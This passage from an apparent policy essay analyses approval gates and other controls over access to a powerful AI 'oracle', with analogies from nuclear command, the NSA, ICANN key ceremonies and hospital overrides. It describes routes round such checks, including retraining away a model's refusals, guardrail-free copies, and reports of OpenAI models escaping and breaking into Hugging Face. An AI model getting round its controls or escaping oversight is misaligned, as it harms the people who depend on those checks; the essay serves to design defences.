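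A model's refusals still slow a coercer down. Threatening an approver is quick, but retraining a model to comply takes skilled people and computing power, and leaves records. Forethought thinks many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, and this delay might deter them. However, a patient chief executive could avoid suspicion by telling his engineers to reduce unnecessary refusals, a change the operators would probably welcome.

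## Ways to the model that avoid the check, and who can switch it off

A chief executive could avoid needing approval by having his engineers train away the model's refusals, or by using some part of the company that the approval rule doesn't cover. He could also abolish the rule. The case for these checks depends on his being unable to do any of this.

### Routes round the gate

The administrators who install the gate's software, repair its servers and replace its disks could disable the check, or read an answer before the machine encrypts it. If each person again has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the risk of a wrongful approval under a 3-of-5 rule is 0.116%. If any one of four administrators can alter the gate alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Requiring two of the four to act together reduces the risk to 1.4%, still twelve times the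 figure for wrongful approvals. Only requiring three brings it below that figure, to 0.048%.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can bypass the gate by running the model on a large enough group of suitable computers. Engineers can read the weights while they train the model, before anyone has a reason to lock them away, and they usually save many intermediate versions. The owner therefore has to track every copy from the first day of training.

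Companies also make unrestricted versions on purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that safety tests often use guardrail-free models. The models that broke into Hugging Face were guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model. Researchers who run such models for good reasons could also misuse them. A rule that names only the finished oracle would not cover these models, so it should cover every version that anyone makes from the oracle.

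Another model of similar strength is the hardest route to close. An operator could use a rival company's oracle, or a successor that his own company is still training. Forethought's remedy for exclusive access is to share the ability among several independent institutions, but each of them is another place where somebody might ask without approval. Sharing still seems the better choice against a coup, though it is more doubtful for weapons, because a single misuse can be enough to do the harm even if others have the same advice.

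Inside a single company, the check is strongest at a point that every route to the model passes through. OpenAI has built something like this for its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a service called Control Room, which checks a research job's authorization each time the job requests output from a model and refuses every request if the service itself fails.

### The National Security Agency after Snowden

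The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, has tried to stop administrators acting alone. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million secret documents from its systems. In June 2013 the agency began 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, one of which required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms.

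Congress asked for an audit, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General issued as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors examined seven of the measures and visited four sites. They judged that the agency had carried out two measures effectively and two partly, one of which was the two-person rule. It had not effectively carried out the other three.

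The agency had no guidance on managing the keys for the two-person rule, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites. Requiring two people to enter gives little protection if one can open any rack while the other isn't watching. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the published report as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell how easily someone could have exploited the gaps.

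According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the agency also did not know before the leak how many users had special access. Officials had kept the number on a spreadsheet they no longer had. They withdrew some users' privileges, made those users reapply, and reported a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. The list of staff allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency asked them all to reapply, compared the applications with an estimate it could not support, and called the job complete. Their number also rose over the following year.

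In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors found that some of the 34 were only partly complete, and that staff had sometimes written the supporting reports afterwards. The agency replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nobody can eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the agency should have had a plan. In July 2018 the security company Sophos reported that an audit had found the two-person controls were still not properly in place.

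The agency had a recent disaster to learn from and a director who wanted the work finished within two years. An AI company with a product to release will probably find such work harder. Before adding approvers, an oracle's owner should list every person and program that can access the weights, and have someone other than the people doing the work decide when a safeguard is finished.

### Approval for access to the weights

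Under multi-party approval, an employee who wants to read or move the weights must request access, and a system grants it only after at least one other authorized person agrees. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among its security controls when it strengthened them in May 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions multi-party approval, detailed logging and encryption for unreleased weights.

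Approving requests to copy the model's weights is much easier than approving questions. People who use a model don't need the file, because a server loads it for them, so requests to copy it should be rare. An approver can check whether a recorded job needs the copy and whether the destination is on a list of permitted machines. But the owner still has to trust the people who maintain the approval system, and the server, which loads the weights without approval. Neither company's description shows whether the rule applies to its most senior staff, or whether any of the approvers work outside the company.

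### Hardware that proves what it is running

Special processors can prove which software a machine is running, a technique called remote attestation. It could close the gap in the oracle's design that lets the owner's engineers alter the machine to skip its checks. Combined with a split key to the weights, it would work like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
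2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it is about to run, including the code that checks approvals.
3. An approver's device sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the number together with the hash, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
4. The device compares the hash with that of the software the approvers agreed to. If they match, it sends its share of the key through an encrypted connection that only this software can read.

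If an administrator removes the check, the hash changes and the machine never receives enough shares to decrypt the weights. The chip also encrypts the machine's memory, which makes it harder for the administrator to copy the weights while they are in use.

The approvers must trust the manufacturer, which could vouch for a false key or obey a secret order to do so. They must also trust whoever inspected the software, since a matching hash shows only that the program is the one they agreed to, not that it is free of mistakes. Outside engineers should be able to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash. When someone finds a flaw, the approvers' devices have to stop accepting the old version, or an administrator could reinstall it.

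Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that could extract the secret keys behind such proofs using inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server. With those keys, an altered machine can pass for an unaltered one. Customers mostly buy this hardware to protect their data from a cloud company that has little reason to attack its own servers. An oracle's owner might have a strong reason to do so, and has physical access because it owns the building. The machines would be safer in a place that someone else guards, where the owner's engineers could enter only under escort.

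None of this helps if a readable copy of the weights already exists elsewhere. To prevent that, the owner would have to train the model inside the same protected machines, which would make research slower and more awkward.

### Chips that need regular signatures

*d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposes a control that would also cover copied weights. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Buterin wanted this to let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. He offered it as a stronger step in case legal liability for harm was not enough.

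In Buterin's scheme the signatures would not name particular machines, so the signing bodies would have to authorize all the hardware or none of it. That stops them from favouring their friends, but it makes the scheme a poor check on one oracle, because to stop a company that was running its model without approvals, they would have to halt everyone else's large AI systems as well.

A designer could change this by having the bodies sign for particular machines running particular software. Stolen weights would then be of little use, because the thief's computers would get no signatures. But the bodies could also switch off the machines of a government's critics or a company's competitors and leave everyone else's running, and that power might attract the people the checks are meant to restrain. Buterin's blunter version seems wiser for chips in general, but signatures for particular machines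 could suit the few data centres large enough to run an oracle.

Requiring every signature also risks unnecessary stoppages. If each of the three bodies independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, the hardware would stop in about 3% of weeks, or a week and a half each year. A grace period would avoid most of these stoppages but would give anyone evading the rule the same extra time. The scheme also works only if chip makers build the component properly, owners don't find a way to disable it, and the three bodies stay independent of the governments that host them. It does nothing about hardware already sold without the component.

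### What AI companies document about their own staff

AI companies' safety documents mostly cover threats from outsiders and from the models themselves. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes further than most. It recommends that, once AI can replace a company's whole research staff or has doubled the pace of progress, the whole industry should ensure that even malicious employees with the highest access gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require rules for internal use and restrictions that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round them. Anthropic also points out that internal tools may be less restricted than public products and that insiders could modify a model.

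However, this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if one careful company slowed down, less careful ones would set the pace. This argument has some force for expensive security against foreign spies, but it seems weaker for restrictions on a company's own chief executive, which should take far less time and which no competitor can prevent.

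Anthropic plans, regardless of what others do, to log all critical AI development and to search the logs with AI for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The plan covers work on building AI, so an executive who asked Claude how to overturn an election might fall outside it. The policy describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not firm commitments. Still, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the roadmap without the redactions in the public version, so any of those employees could notice if the company quietly dropped one of its safeguards.

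OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. An oracle that only answers questions uses no tools, so it would not necessarily be covered. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the statement, the monitoring of internal use mainly looks for models getting round security restrictions, leaking data and sending sensitive information to unauthorized places. These are signs of a misbehaving model, and an answer that helps an authorized employee plan a crime would show none of them.

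OpenAI has some protection against its own staff. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions screening and training them, and watching for unusual activity. But the company's monitoring is mainly a response to models that escaped, and the outside evaluators who started work in November are not assigned to examine what employees ask the models.

A recent criminal case, if the allegations are true, gives a small example of the gap. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used the company's AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charges are unproven,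 and searching documents is very different from consulting an oracle.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls:

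- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

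All four concern how models behave and whether the controls on them work. None mentions employees or executives who misuse a model that is doing exactly what they ask. An auditor could find a company fully compliant with the accord while its chief executive regularly questioned an unrestricted oracle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

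The board committee could still help against misuse, because auditors would report to it directly and not through the chief executive. The signatories could add one sentence to the accord requiring each company to log its staff's use of its strongest models and let the auditor read the log. That sentence would restrain the signatories themselves, which may be why a voluntary agreement is unlikely to contain it. They say it may make sense to turn the accord into law over time, and a legislature would have less reason to leave the sentence out.

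### Changing the rule

An employee can also get around a rule by changing the instructions the system follows. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any question, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

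Users noticed the change to Grok within hours because its answers were strange. If someone altered an oracle's gate to let one operator through without approval, nobody would notice anything odd. Publishing the gate's software would help outsiders only if they could confirm that the machine was running the published version, which is what remote attestation is for.

Changing the gate's rules, such as the threshold, the list of approvers or the hash of the permitted software, should be harder than approving a question. If three of five approvers were enough for either, three conspirators could replace the other two with allies and remove the provision that lets one objector block a question. Every later approval would then look unanimous. Requiring four signatures for a rule change would make this much harder.

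Lock-outs make a 4-of-5 rule impractical for questions, but they matter little for a rule change that must wait thirty days anyway, since the approvers can sign at any time in that month. The gate would post the proposed change in the log, and the witnesses would send it to the regulator, the board and the staff before it took effect. A stricter rule could take effect immediately. Removing an approver should count as loosening the rule, even if it looks like a stricter one, because it is an easy way to get rid of someone who refuses.

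Companies' present procedures are weaker than this. Under OpenAI's framework, its legal department oversees updates, a board committee receives the important ones, and the company publishes them with reasons within 30 days afterwards, so outsiders may learn of a change only once it is in force. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February version dropped an earlier promise to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic did this openly and explained why, but even with notice, outsiders can only object to a new rule unless somebody has given them the power to stop it.

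Even a thirty-day delay depends on the machine that counts the days and on the people who receive the notice acting on it. The owner can also leave the existing check in force and build another route to the model that avoids it.

### Leaders who want the rule gone

Forethought calls for security that holds even against senior executives, but it also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. These positions seem to conflict, because safeguards that leaders can remove appear to offer little real protection against them.

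The demand makes more sense when a leader has to act quietly. A chief executive who wants a few private sessions with a guardrail-free model would not want to dismiss the security team, because people would ask why. If the system blocks him, he has to order someone to break a rule, and that person may refuse or talk. Forethought also thinks that safeguards are harder to remove when they work efficiently and people have heard convincing reasons for them.

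Leaders may also weaken a check without meaning to seize power. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no security measures. OpenAI says that it takes such concerns seriously and has since slowed some development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let leaders reject the recommendations of the company's own safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Release deadlines probably threaten an oracle's approval rule more often than plots do, and a plotter could use a deadline as a pretext for weakening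 the rule.

Forethought gives government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means as examples of safeguards that nobody can remove unilaterally. A company's leader can't abolish a regulator, and a minister who uses a company's oracle can't alter the limits the company built into it. In both cases, someone outside the leader's organisation holds part of the control. The same reasoning favours giving a court or a foreign institution some shares of the key to the weights, so that the owner can't start the oracle under new rules without that institution's cooperation. This works only if the owner has no complete copy of its own, and few companies would accept that for their most valuable property unless the law required it.

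This kind of protection depends on the company and the government remaining rivals to some degree. If a head of state and the head of an AI company wanted the same thing, one could relax the oversight while the other changed the terms of service. Forethought proposes building agreement early, while nobody knows who will end up in control and even powerful people have reason to want limits on whoever does. The timing seems right, because once an oracle exists, its operators can ask it how best to argue for abolishing the approvals. The gate should therefore classify any question about its own rules as dangerous.

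## Approval in an urgent crisis

A leader who wants to remove an approval rule can complain that it is too slow, and in an emergency that may be true. In the substations example, approval takes more than an hour, most of it spent waiting for objections. That is fast enough for planning repairs, but far too slow if the substations are failing one after another.

### The always/never dilemma

The people who control nuclear weapons face a similar problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains it, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Deterrence requires weapons that work even after a surprise attack, but measures that make them easier to fire in the confusion also make them easier to fire by mistake or without permission. Scott Sagan, who warned that extra guards can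 make a site less secure, thought that American military commands had been "asked to do the impossible", according to the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

An oracle's approval process should let every proper urgent question through in time and block every improper one. Each extra approval required makes an improper answer less likely but a late answer more likely.

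A delayed answer can lead to harm that the oracle could have prevented, such as deaths from a poison that doctors couldn't identify. A wrongly released answer may do much more harm. Suppose a timely answer would prevent harm D in a real emergency, and answering a false claim of emergency would cause harm M. If the probability that the claim is true is p, releasing the answer does more good than harm on average when pD > (1 − p)M, or p > M/(D + M). If misuse would be 20 times as bad as delay, the answer should be released only if the claim is more than 95% likely to be true. If misuse would be 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

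Nobody can estimate these numbers well during a crisis, so the owner should decide in advance how much proof to require for each kind of question. A question about the antidote to a known poison needs very little.

An oracle's designers can put more weight on preventing unauthorized use than nuclear planners can, at least until hospitals and power grids come to depend on the oracle. An enemy who expects American missiles to fail might attack for that reason, but few people would gain from knowing that an oracle sometimes answers an hour late.

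### The president's sole authority

In the United States, the president alone can decide to use nuclear weapons. A Minuteman crew checks only that the order is genuine, and nobody else has to agree that it is wise.

The American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how American commanders planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August 1945, until President Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates the formal rule to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the president, to make whenever he considered it necessary. Fear of a sudden Soviet attack later shaped the procedures, which NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* describes as emphasizing speed and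 efficiency.

The president does not need the agreement of his military advisers or Congress to order a nuclear launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). He can ask for his advisers' opinions, but they must then pass on and carry out his order. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but an underground launch crew sees only a valid code and knows little about the circumstances.

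Some reformers would require a second official in the executive branch, such as the defence secretary, to agree to a nuclear launch. Some members of Congress would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. Opponents usually reply that enemy missiles might land before the president could consult anyone else. The president could also dismiss an official who refused and ask the deputy. It is unclear whether Congress may impose such limits. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) reports that most legal experts think Congress decides how the military is organized and equipped while the president makes tactical decisions, but the line between the two is not always clear.

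The argument from speed is strong when missiles are already on their way, but much weaker for a first strike, which a president can usually consider for hours or days. Yet the same procedure, designed for the most urgent case, covers both. An oracle's owner could avoid this by reserving a fast procedure for real emergencies.

Another proposal is to allow more time for the decision. The United States has built the ability to respond while under attack, before it loses most of its nuclear forces and perhaps the president. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, argues that the option of a delayed response would make everyone safer because it would ease the pressure to decide within minutes. Approvers could apply the same idea by asking an operator what would be lost by waiting an hour, since often it will be very little.

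### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the heat on the Soviet submarines was extreme and their equipment was breaking down. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, adds that communications were unreliable and that the Americans did not know how close some commanders might have come to using nuclear weapons.

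Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans even if it meant dying. In his account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov and the political officer Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) gives the more popular version, in which Savitsky ordered the launch and Maslennikov agreed. That would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board, so his consent was also needed, and he refused.

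The evidence for a formal refusal is thin. Orlov's account of the decision mentions a consultation but no vote. Arkhipov described the events in a talk at a 1997 conference in Moscow, and the National Security Archive reads the talk as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo. But Arkhipov tried to avoid that subject and his own part in it.

In both versions, another senior officer helped a furious and exhausted Savitsky choose differently while the submarine was under pressure from its pursuers. This suggests a second opinion can be quick enough to be useful. Savitsky also had a safer option, which was to surface. Approvers who refuse an urgent question should likewise try to offer an alternative, such as a narrower question or a less capable model. Arkhipov was there by chance, so B-59 supports having a third person more than it shows that any rule worked.

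### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency was running a drill during a shift change, and a misunderstanding between two supervisors had left the drill without enough supervision.

The officer who sent the alert claimed to have believed the threat was real. Staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, would not at first judge the claim because they could not interview the officer. But one of them pointed out that the officer correctly remembered hearing "This is not a drill" in the drill message (MPR News, 2018). The FCC later accepted the claim. It found that the officer had failed to hear or understand the instructions saying that it was an exercise, and that the officer's agency did not require a second officer to confirm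 an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

Two officers must now validate an alert. That would keep someone from sending one by a slip of the hand, and it takes only seconds. It helps less against a misunderstanding, because two officers who hear the same confusing message may both believe it. The second officer would need another source, such as a call to the military command that tracks missiles.

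The agency also had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports that the first official denial, on social media, came after 13 minutes, and that a correction reached people through the alert systems after 38 minutes. Hawaii could send a correction, but an oracle's answer can't be taken back once it passes the gate, so there is more reason to spend a few minutes checking it first.

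### The internet's master key

The domain name system translates website names and other internet names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the translation, and the chain of signatures starts with a master key for the "root" of the system. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates these names, keeps the key in secure facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of the facilities to sign the material the system will need for the next three months.

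They call these meetings key signing ceremonies. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven trusted people to get at the key and use it:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
- Two safe controllers each open one safe. One safe holds the device that stores the key, and the other holds the smartcards that activate it.
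- Three of seven "crypto officers", who come from outside the organizations that run the system, bring the keys to the deposit boxes where their cards are.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also calls for a second witness and a system administrator, which brings the total to nine people. If the storage device fails, five of another seven outsiders must help restore the key from its backup. The smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so the protection comes from the people, safes and cameras.

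IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, calculates that if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million. The binomial formula supports this. With two people available for each of the four jobs besides crypto officer, the chance that at least three crypto officers and at least one person in each of those jobs are dishonest is 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or about one in three million. This assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', which is doubtful for the jobs that ICANN fills itself.

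In February 2020, the lock on a safe failed the day before a root KSK ceremony. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), an account by the head of IANA, reports that a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days while the staff worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late. The delay did no harm, because the rules schedule each ceremony at least 33 days before anyone needs the new signatures.

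The pandemic was more serious, since the crypto officers live around the world and could not travel. Davies calls this dispersal, which protects against collusion, "your worst enemy" in such a recovery. The designers had allowed for ceremonies without enough outsiders after a disaster, but had not clearly defined what would justify one. So ICANN revised its rules in early April and put a plan to its board, which ICANN (2020) records in its minutes:

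| Option | What happens | Who decides to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hold the April ceremony as usual | The head of IANA |
| B | Use only the three crypto officers who live in the United States | ICANN's president, if the ceremony can't take place by 8 May |
| C | Use only staff near Los Angeles, without the outsiders present | The board, if the ceremony can't take place by 19 June |
| D | Stop signing the root, with a high risk of widespread outages | – |

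Without new signatures, computers that check them would have begun rejecting internet names in July. The board approved the plan on 16 April, and ICANN held the signing ceremony on 23 April with seven people in the building. Four crypto officers had sent their credentials to four members of staff near Los Angeles. The officers watched by video and could interrupt, and the public could watch a live stream. The participants produced nine months of signatures so that nobody had to meet again that year, and ICANN released them in three-month instalments.

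Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model. He had a point, because ICANN's employees held every card used to satisfy the 3-of-7 rule, and the independent outsiders could protect the key only by watching and objecting. An outside auditor, the cameras and the live stream made up for much of this. ICANN could also have replaced the key if somebody had misused it.

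An oracle's owner can copy much of ICANN's plan, including its written steps, deadlines and different decision-makers. The cameras are harder to copy because the oracle's answer may be dangerous to show. ICANN also had weeks to prepare, and it wrote its rules for unusual ceremonies only after the crisis had begun. The 2020 practice statement now requires any departure from normal controls to be limited to what is necessary, approved by management and recorded in writing.

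### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have much more experience of emergencies than ICANN does. A doctor may normally open only the records of her own patients, but she can't wait for permission when a stranger arrives unconscious. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that clinicians must be able to bypass the controls in a crisis, because access to the information then matters more than privacy. This emergency override relaxes the normal approvals and triggers a review afterwards. The doctor typically gives a reason, and someone is supposed to check it.

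*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to be exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit. This use was probably legitimate, because care is unpredictable and honest people will override a rule every day if it fits badly with their work. But frequent overrides make it easy to hide an improper search among thousands of proper ones.

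*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* reached a similar result by simulation. A large hospital could not feasibly audit every entry, and checking even a few percent of them was a very large job.

If ordinary approval were slow, an oracle's operators would be under pressure to use the emergency override for routine requests, and they would learn which words made a request sound urgent. Making ordinary approval quick enough for routine work therefore also protects the override.

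### One crisis and five designs

Suppose hostile software begins disconnecting a country's substations at 3:00 one morning. At 3:30 the batteries behind the remaining controls will run out, and the country will be without power for a week. An engineer asks the oracle for a command that would stop the software everywhere at once. An attacker could also use the answer to learn how to shut down the same machines. The oracle needs eight minutes to find the command and the engineer needs five to use it, so she must have it by 3:25.

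| Design | Answer arrives | Check on the answer before release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 4:43 | Three approvers, half an hour |
| Approvers on call | 3:20 | Three approvers, seven minutes |
| Question approved in advance | 3:09 | None |
| Lower threshold with automatic disclosure | 3:18 | None |
| Release unless someone vetoes | 3:18 | Ten minutes for anyone awake to object |
| Override that expires | 3:09 | None |

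With approvers on call, the five on duty read the question by 3:05 and each says yes or no, which replaces the hour's wait for objections. Three of them then read the answer while the engineer prepares. They may not understand all of it in seven minutes, but they can see whether it concerns her substations. Keeping five people awake at all hours takes about 25 staff, each working 220 eight-hour days a year. Letting the approvers sleep at home would be cheaper, but if each has a 70% chance of answering the phone in time, at least three of the five will answer only 84% of the time.

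Approving questions in advance lets a panel make the judgement before a crisis. The panel would agree that certain control rooms may ask how to stop an attack on certain equipment, and software would check that a request made during an attack fits those terms. This is the fastest of the safer designs. It fails if nobody foresaw the kind of attack, and the panel will be tempted to write vague permissions to cover everything. Early in the nuclear age, American presidents similarly considered giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in case an attack cut off communications. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating the ability to launch early in a crisis endangers stability. Permissions for an oracle are less alarming if they name the recipients as well as the questions, and expire after some months.

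A lower threshold might let two of the five approvers release the answer, with an automatic notice to the regulator, the court and the other approvers. In the crisis, someone reaches two approvers by 3:10. On the earlier invented figures, a 2-of-5 rule is about 20 times as likely to allow a wrongful approval as a 3-of-5 rule. The notice partly makes up for this, because anyone who misuses the answer knows that an investigation will start that morning. It would deter a thief or an ambitious manager much better than someone who expects to control the police within hours.

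If the gate releases answers unless someone vetoes them, the oracle starts work immediately and the approvers have from 3:08 to 3:18 to object. But silence then counts as consent, and the attack that is cutting the power may also have cut off the approvers' phones. The Minuteman timer uses a similar rule, which works only because other crews are on duty to inhibit the launch. The gate could require a signal every minute that enough people are able to object, but the owner would then still have to pay for staff to be awake.

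An expiring override lets the engineer in by herself for perhaps half an hour, then starts a review. She gets her answer at 3:09 and can ask follow-up questions as the software counters her efforts. But if an oracle can do a year's thinking in a day, as Forethought thinks possible, half an hour gives her about a week of it. The override therefore needs limits on computing and subject matter as well as time. Renewing it must also require ordinary approval, or operators will keep asking for more time, as the hospital's staff did.

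Most owners would probably do best to give approval for foreseeable emergencies in advance and keep approvers on duty for the rest. Two approvers with automatic disclosure would be enough only when the others can't be reached. Treating silence as approval and allowing self-declared overrides seem too dangerous for anything in the risky tier, though either would be acceptable for an urgent question about a burst water main.

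### Declaring an emergency

All of these fast procedures need someone to declare an emergency. The operator is the worst choice, since the declaration gives her what she wants. The approvers are better, but they have only her account of events. An outside body with its own evidence is better still. A grid regulator can see the voltage falling on its own instruments, and a health agency can ask a second laboratory. Someone there has to be reachable at any hour, so the owner should test that regularly.

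A head of state can declare an emergency for self-serving reasons, and people who stage coups often declare one. A declaration should therefore open the fast procedure only for questions about that emergency. A failing power grid justifies fast approval of questions about substations, but no emergency should speed up approval of questions about which regiments are near the capital, how to take over broadcasters, or how to change the gate's rules.

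A plotter could also fake the evidence, though this is harder when the evidence comes from several sources. Or he could cause a real emergency by planting the hostile software himself. The instrument readings would then match his story, and checking the facts would not expose him. The gate can still limit his gain if it sends the answer only to the control room that needs it and gives him nothing beyond what a real emergency would justify. Afterwards, the reviewers should ask whether the question was proper and who knew about the attack before it started.

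An unusually high number of emergency declarations is a useful warning. If serious emergencies happen about twice a year and the gate records two a week, either the ordinary procedure is too slow or somebody is abusing the fast one. A firm annual limit would be a mistake, because it could keep the gate shut in a real crisis. It would be safer for a high count to trigger an immediate audit and a switch to new approvers from outside the company. A dozen declarations a year would be few enough for people to read every one in full, which the Norwegian hospital could not do.

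Approvers need practice too, but drills can go wrong, as one did in Hawaii. During a drill, approvers' devices should show the usual screens but sign with test keys that the real gate rejects. An approver who mistook the drill for a real crisis would then be unable to release anything, and the owner would learn how easily a false deadline persuades people to sign.
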